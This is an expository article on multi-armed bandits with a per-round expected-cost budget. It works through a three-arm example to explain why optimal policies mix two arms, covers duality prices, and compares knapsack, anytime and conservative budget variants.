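# Multi-armed bandits with a cost budget in every round: regret and safety when the best policy is randomised

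## The problem: unknown rewards, unknown costs and a budget for every round

The multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each of T rounds, a learner, usually an algorithm, pulls one of K arms (the available options) and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each arm has its own fixed reward distribution, which the learner does not know. The aim is to collect as much total reward as possible.

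The name "multi-armed bandit" comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a gambler facing several machines that look the same but pay out differently. The first application was in medicine, where researchers wanted trials that would produce useful data while harming patients as little as possible. Websites now use bandit algorithms to choose headlines and advertisements, and sellers use them to set prices.

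The problem is difficult because the learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulled in each round, which is called bandit feedback. A learner that settled on arm 1 at the start would never find out that arm 2 gives better rewards. It has to use some rounds to try arms that may turn out to be poor (exploration), and it can't use those same rounds to pull the arm that looks best so far (exploitation). Under full feedback, the learner sees after each round what reward every arm would have given, so it has no need to explore because it gets the same information whichever arm it pulls. Slivkins's example is investing, where someone who buys one stock can still look up how all the others did.

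### A second number for every arm

In many applications, each choice has a cost as well as a reward. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) gives the example of a drug that may help with a symptom but should not have too many side effects. Another example is a company that sends notifications to its app's users. Notifications bring customers back, which is the reward, but customers who tire of them may opt out, and the company wants to keep that loss below a certain level. In both cases, each arm (a drug or a way of sending notifications) has an unknown average reward and an unknown average cost, and an arm with an excellent reward may have an unacceptable cost.

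In the constrained version of the problem, each arm *a* has a mean reward $r_a$ and a mean cost $c_a$, both between 0 and 1. The learner knows the budget τ, the highest expected cost it may incur in a single round. Round *t* runs as follows.

1. Using everything it has observed so far, the learner chooses a policy $\pi_t$, which is a probability distribution over the K arms.
2. It draws an arm from $\pi_t$ and pulls it.
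3. It observes one reward and one cost, both from the arm it pulled.

In every round the policy must satisfy

$$\sum_{a=1}^{K} \pi_t(a)\, c_a \le \tau ,$$

and within that limit the learner tries to make the total expected reward, $\sum_t \sum_a \pi_t(a)\, r_a$, as large as possible. A policy that meets the condition is feasible.

*Replicable Constrained Bandits* (Bollini, Genalti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same protocol, with "strategy" for policy and "safe" for feasible, and allows several kinds of cost, each with its own threshold. With one kind of cost, a feasible policy can exist only if at least one arm is feasible by itself, because a policy's expected cost is an average of the arms' costs and can't be lower than the smallest of them. This is no longer true with two kinds. Suppose both budgets are 0.4, one arm has a cost of 0.8 of the first kind and 0 of the second, and another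 arm has the reverse. Each arm exceeds one budget, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected cost of 0.4 of each kind, which meets both. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) studies a setting where a distribution over actions may be feasible although no single action is. The rest of this discussion considers only one kind of cost.

The budget limits the expected cost of the policy, "not the pulled arm", as Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) stress when they introduce the setting in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*. A learner may therefore pull an arm whose mean cost is well above τ, provided that it does so with low enough probability. This requirement is looser than a limit on every arm pulled, so it can allow more reward. Whether it is acceptable depends on the application. It will probably satisfy a company that watches its overall opt-out rate.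 For the drug it is less clear, because a patient who draws the treatment with heavy side effects doesn't benefit from other patients having milder ones.

The learner also can't check whether it meets this condition, because the sum contains the true means $c_a$ and the learner sees only single noisy costs, such as whether one customer opted out. In the first round it hasn't seen any costs, so no algorithm could guarantee a feasible policy from round one without some prior information. Usually this information is a safe arm, which the learner knows from the start to cost less than τ on average. In the 2024 paper, Pacchiano and colleagues suggest that the safe arm could be a company's current practice. It is reasonable to assume that the company knows the reward and cost of a practice it has followed for a while, although their method can also start by estimating them. Bollini and colleagues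 likewise assume a known strategy with cost strictly below the threshold, but only where every round has to respect the budget. If the learner may exceed the budget for a while, it doesn't need such a strategy.

### A running example

The following three arms will serve throughout, with a budget of τ = 0.4.

| Arm | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (safe arm) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
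| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The learner knows the budget and the first row. It has to find out the rest by pulling arms 2 and 3.

Suppose a policy plays arm 1 with probability 0.7 and arm 3 with probability 0.3. Its expected cost is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31, so it is feasible, even though in three rounds out of ten, on average, it pulls an arm that costs twice the budget. Its expected reward is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. An even split between the same two arms would have an expected cost of 0.45, which exceeds the budget. The best feasible policy is a different mixture.

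Rewards and costs rise together in this table so that a tight budget forces the learner to give up reward. In their 2020 experiments, Pacchiano and colleagues instead used four arms with mean rewards 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and mean costs 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The arm with the highest reward also had the second-lowest cost, so for any budget of 0.2 or more, the best policy was to play that arm in every round.

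### Confidence intervals and the upper-confidence-bound rule

Everything the learner knows about an unfamiliar arm comes from averages of past observations, and it needs some measure of how far to trust them. Suppose that it has pulled arm *a* $T_a$ times. Both papers by Pacchiano and colleagues put an interval around each observed average with the radius

$$\beta_a = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta')}{T_a}} ,$$

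called the confidence width. Here δ′ is a small probability that the learner fixes in advance and log is the natural logarithm. The true mean lies above the interval with probability at most δ′, and below it with probability at most δ′.

Suppose the learner has pulled arm 2 a hundred times, with an average cost of 0.32, and uses δ′ = 0.01. The width is √(2 × 4.605 / 100), or about 0.30, so the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.62. The budget of 0.4 is well inside this interval, so the learner still can't tell whether playing arm 2 alone is feasible. Four times as many pulls would halve the width. If the observed average settled at the true value of 0.3, the upper end of the interval would fall to 0.4 after about 920 pulls.

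This width is larger than necessary for observations between 0 and 1, because the formula allows for noise as spread out as a standard normal variable, and such observations can't vary that much. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true mean, gives half the width, about 0.15. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) presents this inequality as the key ingredient of the method described below. But a learner that relies on its intervals in every round needs them all to hold at once, for the rewards and costs of every arm, at both ends, in all T rounds. There are 4KT possible failures, so the 2024 paper sets δ′ to the total permitted failure probability divided by 4KT. With three arms, 10,000 rounds and a total of 0.05, δ′ is 24,000 times smaller than the 0.01 used above. The width after a hundred pulls grows only from 0.30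 to 0.54, because δ′ enters through a logarithm, but an interval extending 0.54 either side of 0.32 excludes only values above 0.86.

The best-known use of these intervals is the upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, for the ordinary problem without costs. In each round the learner adds each arm's average reward to its interval's width, pulls the arm with the highest total, and updates that arm's average and width. Arms it has never pulled have an infinite total, so it tries each arm once before repeating any. The idea, usually called optimism in the face of uncertainty, is to treat each arm as if it were as good as the data plausibly allow. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Lai and Robbins in 1985.

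To see why it works, suppose that every interval contains the true value and that the learner pulls arm *a*, whose mean reward is $\Delta_a$ below the best arm's.

- The upper end for arm *a* is at most $r_a + 2\beta_a$, because the average can overshoot the true mean by one width and the rule then adds another.
- The upper end for the best arm is at least its true mean, $r_a + \Delta_a$.
- The learner preferred arm *a*, so $r_a + 2\beta_a \ge r_a + \Delta_a$, which means $\Delta_a \le 2\beta_a$.

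Substituting the formula for the width into the last inequality and solving for the number of pulls shows that $T_a$ is at most $8\log(1/\delta')/\Delta_a^2$. The learner therefore soon stops pulling an arm that is clearly worse. It keeps pulling one that is nearly as good for much longer, but loses little reward on each pull. Chen and colleagues add up these losses and show that the expected total reward lost, compared with always playing the best arm, grows no faster than $\sqrt{KT}$ times a logarithmic factor. No algorithm can improve on this in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

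Suppose we apply the rule to the running example and ignore the costs. Over 10,000 rounds, with the confidence parameter at 0.05, Chen and colleagues' bound limits the expected number of pulls to about 350 for arm 1 and about 1,070 for arm 2. Arm 3 gets the remaining 8,500 or more. This is close to ideal for collecting reward, but each pull of arm 3 has an expected cost of 0.8, twice the budget for a round.

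Costs can have confidence intervals too, but treating them as optimistically as rewards would be risky. A learner that overestimates a reward loses a little reward and gains information, but if it underestimates a cost, it has already broken the budget by the time it can detect the error.

### The same problem as reinforcement learning with one state

This problem is the single-state case of a constrained Markov decision process. In such a process, the learner moves between states, and each action brings a reward and a cost and determines the probabilities of the next state. The learner tries to maximise expected total reward while keeping expected total cost under a threshold. With only one state, there are no transition probabilities to estimate, and all the uncertainty comes from noise in the observations, as Chen and colleagues point out for the unconstrained case. (Their main treatment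 of online reinforcement learning instead assumes known rewards and unknown transitions.) The learner also does not need to plan, because a pull does not affect which choices it faces later, or to reach distant states to learn about them, because every arm is available in every round.

The mathematics gets simpler too. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) credits Altman's 1999 work with showing that linear programming can compute the best policy of a constrained process. The unknowns in such a program are typically visit frequencies, known as the occupancy measure. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it, for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, as

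$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

With one state and a fixed policy, the probability inside the sum is π(a) at every step. The powers of γ add up to 1/(1 − γ), which the factor in front cancels, so ρ equals π(a). The program over visit frequencies therefore becomes a program over arm probabilities, with one unknown per arm.

The best policy in a constrained process may have to be random, even when the process has only a single state. Researchers have also extended bandit methods to reinforcement learning. Pacchiano and colleagues (2024) list several later works on reinforcement learning in which the learner has a safe policy to fall back on and must keep its expected cumulative cost under a threshold in every round. One of these works directly extends Pacchiano and colleagues' 2020 bandit analysis.

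## Why the best policy mixes arms

Suppose the learner already knew every mean reward and every mean cost. It would still have to choose the probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, and it could do so with a linear program, a problem in which the objective and the constraints are all linear in the unknowns:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{a=1}^{K} \pi_a r_a \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{a=1}^{K} \pi_a c_a \le \tau, \qquad \sum_{a=1}^{K} \pi_a = 1, \qquad \pi_a \ge 0 .$$

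The last two conditions make π a probability distribution. The set of all such distributions is the simplex.

Burnetas, Kanavetas and Katehakis (2015), in *Asymptotically Optimal Multi-Armed Bandit Policies under a Cost Constraint*, base their method on the same program, for a learner who knows the costs and must learn only the rewards. They write that, to their knowledge, Burnetas and Katehakis first formulated a bandit problem with such a side constraint in 1998. If the costs are also unknown, the learner can solve the program again in every round using estimated means, so the form of its solution also matters during learning.

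### The arms as points in a plane

Each arm is a point on a graph with mean cost on the horizontal axis and mean reward on the vertical axis. The arms in the running example are at (0.1, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.9). A policy that mixes two arms lies on the line segment between their points, because its expected cost and expected reward are averages of the two arms' values with the same weights. Mixtures of all the arms fill the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains every point, which is a triangle in this example.

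The budget is a vertical line at cost 0.4, and the feasible policies are the points of the triangle on or to the left of that line. The best policy is the highest of these points. The triangle's upper boundary rises steeply from arm 1 to arm 2 and then less steeply to arm 3. Because the boundary rises all the way, the highest feasible point is where it crosses the budget line.

That crossing lies one fifth of the way along the edge from arm 2 to arm 3, where there is no arm. The learner reaches it by playing arm 2 with probability 0.8 and arm 3 with probability 0.2. Playing only arm 2 would leave a quarter of the budget unspent, and mixing lets the learner spend that quarter on sometimes playing the more expensive arm 3.

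### The weights for a pair of arms

Take two arms *i* and *j* with $c_i \le \tau < c_j$, and let *p* be the probability of the expensive arm *j*. The expected cost is $c_i + p\,(c_j - c_i)$. Setting it equal to τ and solving for *p* gives

$$\pi_j = \frac{\tau - c_i}{c_j - c_i}, \qquad \pi_i = \frac{c_j - \tau}{c_j - c_i} .$$

If arm *j* has the higher reward, this is the best mixture of the two, since any larger share of arm *j* would exceed the budget. Otherwise, arm *i* alone is at least as good.

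The arm whose cost is closer to the budget gets the larger probability. This is a useful check on the formula, because its two weights are easy to swap by mistake. Pacchiano and colleagues state the formula correctly in their 2020 paper but swap the weights in one line of the proof that follows. With the weights swapped, the example's policy would play arm 3 with probability 0.8 and have an expected cost of 0.70.

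If a best policy never needs more than two arms, the learner can find one by checking every arm within the budget and every pair with one arm below the budget and one above it. In the running example, this leaves four candidates.

| Candidate | Probabilities | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 alone | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Arm 2 alone | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Arms 1 and 3 | 4/7 and 3/7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
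| Arms 2 and 3 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.58 |

Arm 3 alone exceeds the budget. Arms 1 and 2 are both within the budget, so no mixture of them can beat the better one, arm 2. The mixture of arms 1 and 3 uses the whole budget but earns no more than arm 2, which has a cost of 0.3, so using the whole budget doesn't guarantee a good policy.

If five of ten arms have costs within the budget, there are five single arms and 25 pairs to check. Pacchiano and colleagues recommend checking them all because it is more efficient than running a general solver, and they note that a learner could first discard arms that can't belong to any optimal pair.

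### Why two arms are enough

Suppose a policy plays three arms with positive probability. Look for changes $d_1, d_2, d_3$ to their probabilities that leave both the total probability and the expected cost as they were:

$$d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = 0, \qquad c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + c_3 d_3 = 0 .$$

These two equations in three unknowns have a nonzero solution *d*. Then −*d* is also a solution, and because reward is linear in the probabilities, at least one of the two directions doesn't lower it. The learner can move in that direction until one of the three probabilities reaches zero, which must happen because the changes sum to zero and so at least one is negative. The resulting policy has one arm fewer, the same expected cost and at least as much reward.

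In the running example, the policy (0.25, 0.45, 0.30) has an expected cost of exactly 0.4 and an expected reward of 0.545. The direction (−2.5, 3.5, −1) satisfies both equations. Adding a tenth of it to the policy gives (0, 0.8, 0.2), which removes arm 1 and raises the expected reward to 0.58.

A learner can repeat this step for as long as its policy uses three or more arms, so some best policy uses at most two. With *m* budgets, there are *m* + 1 equations to satisfy, so any *m* + 2 arms give one more unknown than equations. Repeating the same step therefore reduces the policy to at most *m* + 1 arms. Pacchiano and colleagues state this bound and leave the proof as an exercise. Checking every candidate becomes slower as budgets are added, and with ten arms and three budgets there are already 385 sets of up to four arms.

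In linear programming terms, the step moves a policy towards a corner, or extreme point, of the feasible set, which is a point that doesn't lie strictly between two others in the set. Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Bandits with Linear Constraints*, recall the standard results that a linear program always attains its best value at some corner, and that the corners are the same as the basic feasible solutions, which have no more nonzero variables than there are equations. Burnetas and colleagues turn the budget into an equation by adding a variable for the unspent part. There are then two equations, so at most two variables are nonzero. The policy either mixes two arms whose costs lie on opposite sides of the budget, or plays one arm and leaves some of the budget unspent.

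### The price of the budget

There is another way to prove the two-arm result, and it also puts a price on the budget. Choose any number λ ≥ 0 and give each arm the score $r_a + \lambda(\tau - c_a)$, which adds a bonus for costing less than the budget and deducts a penalty for costing more. For a feasible policy the average bonus can't be negative, so

$$\sum_a \pi_a r_a \ \le\ \sum_a \pi_a \bigl[r_a + \lambda(\tau - c_a)\bigr] \ \le\ \max_a \bigl[r_a + \lambda(\tau - c_a)\bigr] .$$

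Every λ therefore gives a ceiling on what any feasible policy can earn. The dual problem is to find the lowest ceiling,

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_a \bigl[r_a + \lambda(\tau - c_a)\bigr] ,$$

and by the duality theorem of linear programming this lowest ceiling equals the reward of the best policy. The minimising value, λ*, is the price of the budget. In the picture, each λ corresponds to a straight line of slope λ that lies on or above every arm and touches at least one. The ceiling is the line's height at cost τ.

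The scores in the running example are 0.2 + 0.3λ for arm 1, 0.5 + 0.1λ for arm 2 and 0.9 − 0.4λ for arm 3.

| λ | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Below λ = 0.8, arm 3 sets the ceiling, which falls as λ grows. Above 0.8 the ceiling rises, set by arm 2 up to λ = 1.5 and by arm 1 after that. The ceiling is therefore lowest at λ* = 0.8, where it is 0.58. The policy already found earns exactly this much, so no feasible policy can do better, however many arms it mixes.

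The price is also the slope of the edge between arms 2 and 3, (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.8, so an extra 0.01 of budget adds 0.008 of reward. At this price arms 2 and 3 have equal scores, so the price alone doesn't determine how often to play each.

This proof of the two-arm result starts from the fact that, for the best policy, both inequalities above must be equalities at λ*. The policy can therefore play only arms with the top score, which all lie on one straight line in the picture. On that line an arm's cost determines its reward, so mixtures of these arms with the same expected cost have the same expected reward. The learner can match the average cost of several arms with at most two of them, one on each side of the average. With *m* budgets, each budget has its own price and each arm has a list of *m* costs. By Carathéodory's theorem, a result in geometry, any average of these lists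 can then be reproduced with at most *m* + 1 of the arms.

The price also explains why a policy falls short of the best one. Let $\varphi_a$ be the gap between the top score and the score of arm *a*, which linear programming calls the reduced cost. It is 0.14 for arm 1 and zero for the other two arms. Burnetas and colleagues split the total reward that a learner loses into two parts. For a single policy, their identity becomes

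$$\text{best reward} - \sum_a \pi_a r_a \;=\; \sum_a \pi_a \varphi_a \;+\; \lambda^{*}\Bigl(\tau - \sum_a \pi_a c_a\Bigr) .$$

Arm 2 alone and the mixture of arms 1 and 3 both earn 0.5, which is 0.08 below the best policy. Arm 2 has no gap, but playing it alone leaves 0.1 of the budget unspent, which loses 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The mixture spends the whole budget but plays arm 1 with probability 4/7, which loses 4/7 × 0.14 = 0.08. The first policy in the running example, which plays arm 1 with probability 0.7 and arm 3 with probability 0.3, loses 0.098 from playing arm 1 and 0.072 from unspent budget, or 0.17 in total.

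### When one arm is enough, and when policies tie

The best policy is sometimes a single arm. If the arm with the highest reward costs no more than τ, the learner can play it in every round. If it costs less than τ, the price of the budget is zero, because more budget would not raise the reward. A single arm is also best if it is a corner of the upper boundary and its cost equals τ, as with arm 2 when the budget is 0.3. Pacchiano and colleagues overlook this second case when they conclude that the best policy is either the highest-reward arm or a strict mixture of two. The case will probably be rare in practice, because the arm's cost must equal the budget exactly.

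An arm that costs exactly τ may still not be the best policy. Suppose we add a fourth arm to the example, with cost 0.4 and reward 0.55. It uses the whole budget and has a higher reward than any other arm within the budget, but it lies below the edge between arms 2 and 3, so mixing those two arms still earns more, at 0.58.

If the fourth arm instead had cost 0.55 and reward 0.70, it would lie exactly on that edge. Playing arm 2 with probability 0.6 and the new arm with probability 0.4 would then also cost 0.4 and earn 0.58. Any blend of this policy with the original one has the same cost and reward, so there are infinitely many best policies, and most of them use three arms. The two-arm result guarantees only that at least one best policy uses no more than two arms. A user might still prefer the new mixture to the original, because it never pulls an arm costing more than 0.55, while the original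 sometimes pulls one costing 0.8.

Ties can also occur when several arms share the highest reward. Liu and colleagues give another example from problems with a limited supply of one resource, in which two arms yield the same reward per unit of the resource. Their learner may also pull nothing, which adds a point at the origin, and both arms lie on the same straight line from the origin.

### Moving the budget

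As τ grows, the best policy moves along the upper boundary of the triangle. No policy is feasible when τ is below 0.1, the cost of arm 1.

| Budget τ | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Reward | Price λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.350 | 1.5 |
| 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.485 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| 0.31 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.508 | 0.8 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.8 |
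| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

When the budget reaches 0.3, arm 1 drops out of the mix and arm 3 comes in. The reward doesn't jump there, but the price does. Removing a little budget lowers the reward by 1.5 per unit, while adding a little raises it by only 0.8 per unit, so the price at exactly 0.3 isn't unique. The upper boundary of a convex hull can only get flatter from left to right, so the price never rises as the budget grows, and the first units of budget add the most reward.

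In this table the probabilities also change gradually, but they may jump when a mean reward changes. With the budget held at 0.4, arm 2 belongs in the best policy only while its mean reward is above 0.40, which is what a mixture of arms 1 and 3 earns at arm 2's cost of 0.3. If arm 2's mean reward is 0.41, the best policy plays it with probability 0.8 and earns a total reward of 0.508. If it is 0.39, the best policy mixes only arms 1 and 3 and earns 0.5. A change of 0.02 in one mean therefore replaces most of the policy but changes the best attainable reward by only 0.008. This is reassuring about the reward of a learner working from estimates, since a small error can lead it to a very different policy that earns nearly as much.

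### Several states and the number of random choices

In a constrained Markov decision process, a policy has a separate distribution over actions in each state. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) gives the usual definition for counting a policy's randomisations, under which a state has *m* randomisations if the policy gives positive probability to *m* + 1 actions there. By this count, the best policy in the running example has one randomisation.

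A result in Altman's 1999 work, reissued electronically as *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021), guarantees an optimal policy in which the total number of randomisations across all states is no greater than the number of constraints. With one budget, a process with a thousand states therefore needs a random choice in at most one state, and only between two actions. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (Baas, Braaksma and Boucherie, 2024) uses this result to design trials that assign patients to treatments under statistical constraints.

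The reasoning is the same as for arms. The linear program over visit frequencies has one equation per state, to balance the visits, and one constraint per budget. With *S* states and *m* budgets, a corner has at most *S* + *m* positive frequencies. If the process reaches every state, each state has at least one positive frequency, which leaves at most *m* for extra actions. Setting *S* = 1 gives the *m* + 1 arms of the bandit.

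The bound doesn't require discounting future rewards. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves it for long-run averages with finitely many states, and *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) extends the result to countably many states.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, describes a process with two states, left and right, and two kinds of reward. Moving from left to right earns 1 of the main reward but −1 of the other, staying on the left earns nothing, and staying on the right earns 1 of both. Only the first step counts, and the expected value of the second reward must not be negative. If the process starts on the left with probability 0.8, the best policy under the post's formula is to stay there with probability 0.75, for an expected main reward of 0.4. Always staying earns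 only 0.2, and always moving breaks the constraint. If the process starts on the left with probability 0.6 instead, the best probability of staying falls to one third, so no single policy is best for every starting distribution, as one would be without the constraint.

The post also gives a reason to avoid randomising. When a website chooses at random what each visitor sees, it is harder to explain its decisions or hold anyone accountable for them. But forbidding random choices can greatly reduce the reward. Suppose one arm has no cost and no reward, while another has reward 1 and cost 0.41, just over a budget of 0.4. The best single arm within budget earns nothing, while the best mixture earns about 0.98. With many states, even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method. For a bandit it is easy, because the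 learner only has to check each arm's cost.

A policy with a small number of randomisations can still use chance often. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves a similar bound for discounted problems with countably many states, but according to its abstract, such a policy may still have to randomise infinitely often over time. In the running example, the learner draws at random between arms 2 and 3 in every round.

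Burnetas and colleagues avoid these draws by treating the probabilities as frequencies. When the means are known and the costs are rational numbers, a learner can repeat a fixed block of pulls, such as arm 2 four times and then arm 3 once. Each block costs 4 × 0.3 + 0.8 = 2, or 0.4 per round. Playing arm 3 last keeps the average cost up to each round within the budget, as their constraint requires. The same schedule would break a budget that limits each round separately, because the learner plays arm 3 with certainty in every fifth round, at an expected cost of 0.8.

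## What the budget constrains, and what counts as a violation

The fixed block of four pulls of arm 2 followed by one of arm 3 matches the optimal mixture in the long run but violates a budget that applies to every round. Whether this matters depends on which cost the budget should limit, and the literature on constrained bandits contains at least four answers. The table applies each answer to the running example over 10,000 rounds, assuming that every observed cost is either 0 or 1, for example 0 if a customer stays and 1 if they opt out.

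| Quantity under the limit | Condition | Best expected reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of the policy | at most 0.4 in every round | 0.58 |
| Mean cost of the arm pulled | at most 0.4 in every round | 0.50 |
| Observed cost | at most 0.4 in every round | no arm qualifies |
| Total observed cost | at most 4,000 over the run | just under 0.58 |

A limit on the mean cost of each arm pulled rules out arm 3, although the optimal mixture plays it in only a fifth of rounds on average. The best policy is then to play arm 2 in every round, for a reward of 0.5. Pacchiano and colleagues (2024) study both this limit and the limit on the policy's expected cost.

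A limit on each observed cost is much stricter. Arm 1 has a mean cost of only 0.1, but if each cost is either 0 or 1, a tenth of its pulls still have a cost of 1. Such a limit is only useful when an arm's costs stay close to their mean. Models that use observed costs therefore usually limit the sum over many rounds, where random deviations from the mean partly cancel.

### One budget for the whole run

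The standard model of this kind comes from *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013). The learner starts with a fixed supply of one or more resources. Each pull brings a reward and uses a random amount of each resource, and the run ends after T rounds or as soon as the total use of some resource exceeds its supply. In one of the paper's examples, a retailer with limited stock offers a price to each customer in turn. The arms are the possible prices, and a sale earns the offered price and uses one item.

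With a supply of 4,000 for 10,000 rounds, the learner can spend an average of 0.4 per round. *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case Analysis* (Sankararaman and Slivkins, 2020) gives the linear program that results from replacing the total supply with this average. For the running example, this is the program already solved, with a value of 0.58, so no learner can expect to earn more than 5,800 over the run, even one that knows all the means.

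The knapsack model puts no limit on when the learner spends. It could plan to play arm 3 for the first 2,000 rounds and arm 2 for the other 8,000, with an expected cost of 1,600 + 2,400 = 4,000 and an expected reward of 5,800 if the supply lasts. In each of the first 2,000 rounds, its expected cost would be twice the per-round budget. This is harmless if the cost is stock leaving a warehouse, but probably not if it is side effects in the first 2,000 patients.

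The learner's best next choice also depends on how much of the supply it has already used. If it has 2,100 left at the halfway point, it can use 0.42 per round and should play arm 3 with probability 0.24. With 1,900 left, the probability falls to 0.16. Badanidiyuru and colleagues doubt that any efficient algorithm can compute the best history-dependent policy in general, even when the distributions are known. Ignoring the history loses little reward here. If the learner draws from the same 0.8–0.2 mixture throughout, its total cost has a standard deviation of about 49, so it exhausts the supply early in roughly half of all runs. Averaged over all runs, it loses about 49 rounds, or 28 of the 5,800 in reward.

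Mixing can matter far more when there are several resources. In an example from Badanidiyuru and colleagues, each of *d* arms earns 1 per pull and uses one unit of its own resource. If there are *B* units of each resource, a learner that plays a single arm earns *B*, while one that rotates through all the arms earns *dB*.

The best choice also depends on whether the number of rounds is limited. *Budget-Constrained Multi-Armed Bandits with Multiple Plays* (Zhou and Tomlin, 2017) considers play that ends only when the budget runs out, so the best choice is the one that earns the most reward per unit of cost. In the running example this is arm 1, which earns the least per round but has a ratio of 2, against 1.67 for arm 2 and 1.125 for arm 3. A budget of 4,000 covers about 40,000 pulls of arm 1, for a reward of 8,000, but only about 5,000 pulls of arm 3, for a reward of 4,500.

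### Limits on the running total

*Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (Elumar, Tekin and Yağan, 2025) requires the total observed cost after *t* rounds to be at most τ*t*, for every *t*. This is stricter than the ordinary knapsack budget, which imposes the condition only at the last round. One of the paper's examples is a satellite, for which a lifetime energy budget would be too lenient because it can't use energy that its solar panels have not yet collected.

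Suppose arms 2 and 3 always cost exactly 0.3 and 0.8. A pull of arm 2 saves 0.1 and a pull of arm 3 overspends by 0.4, so the learner needs four pulls of arm 2 before it can pull arm 3 without breaking the limit. A learner that draws from the optimal mixture will pull arm 3 too early, in one of the first four rounds, with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent. If it avoids arm 3 in those rounds, it will still break the limit eventually, because its savings go up and down at random with no tendency to grow. The repeated block of four pulls of arm 2 followed by one of arm 3 meets the limit exactly.

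When costs are 0 or 1, any pull might cost 1, so the learner can't be sure of staying within the limit until round 3, when its allowance reaches 1.2. Elumar and colleagues therefore let the learner skip a round at no cost and no reward. One simple method pulls the arm a knapsack algorithm recommends and skips whenever that pull could break the limit, but its spending tends to stay close to the limit, so it skips often. Their own algorithm aims to spend slightly less than the budget, which builds up a reserve for later high-cost pulls. In their simulations, it collected considerably more reward than simple adaptations of knapsack algorithms.

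*Conservative bandits* also limit a running total, but of reward. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new designs for its website and can't afford to fall more than 10 per cent below its current revenue at any time. If $r_0$ is the mean reward of the current design (the default arm) and α is the fraction the company can afford to lose, the arms $a_1, a_2, \dots$ that it plays must satisfy

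$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} r_{a_s} \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\, r_0\, t \qquad \text{for every } t .$$

In the running example, this condition has no effect if arm 1 is the default, because both other arms earn more. The company could play arm 3 in every round at a cost of 0.8, so the condition protects its income but does not limit a separate cost.

If arm 2 is the default and α is 0.1, the company must average at least 0.45. Each pull of arm 2 exceeds this by 0.05, and a pull of arm 1 falls 0.25 short, so five pulls of arm 2 offset one of arm 1. A learner that has never tried arm 1 must allow for a reward of zero, so it has to play arm 2 nine times before it can try an unfamiliar arm in round 10. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues makes this kind of check in every round. It computes a cautious estimate of what the running total would be after playing the arm chosen by the upper-confidence-bound rule, and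 plays the default if the estimate is too low.

One alternative is to play the default arm at the start until it has built up enough reward to cover the losses from all later exploration. In the worst case, this multiplies the usual loss of reward by about 1/(α$r_0$), which is 20 here. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues instead adds a loss proportional to K/(α$r_0$), up to logarithmic factors, which becomes a smaller share of the total loss as the run gets longer. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid an extra loss of this order in the worst case, even if the condition applies only to the final total. But in their experiments, a method that protected only the final total did very well because it could explore early.

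Wu and colleagues first write their condition with observed rewards, then replace these with the arms' mean rewards so that bad luck doesn't count as a violation. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) keeps the observed rewards and calls the result a sample-path constraint. Observed revenue seems to be the right quantity for a company that has to pay its bills from the cash it receives.

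In all these models, what the learner may do now depends on what it did earlier. With a per-round budget, however, the limit on a policy's expected cost is the same in every round, whatever happened before, so the learner can't save budget for later.

### Signed and positive violation

If a learner sometimes exceeds the per-round budget, the excess can be added up in different ways. The policy of round *t* exceeds the budget by $v_t = \sum_a \pi_t(a)\,c_a - \tau$, which is negative if the policy costs less than the budget. The signed violation, $\sum_t v_t$, lets savings in some rounds offset excesses in others. The positive violation, $\sum_t \max\{0, v_t\}$, counts only the excesses.

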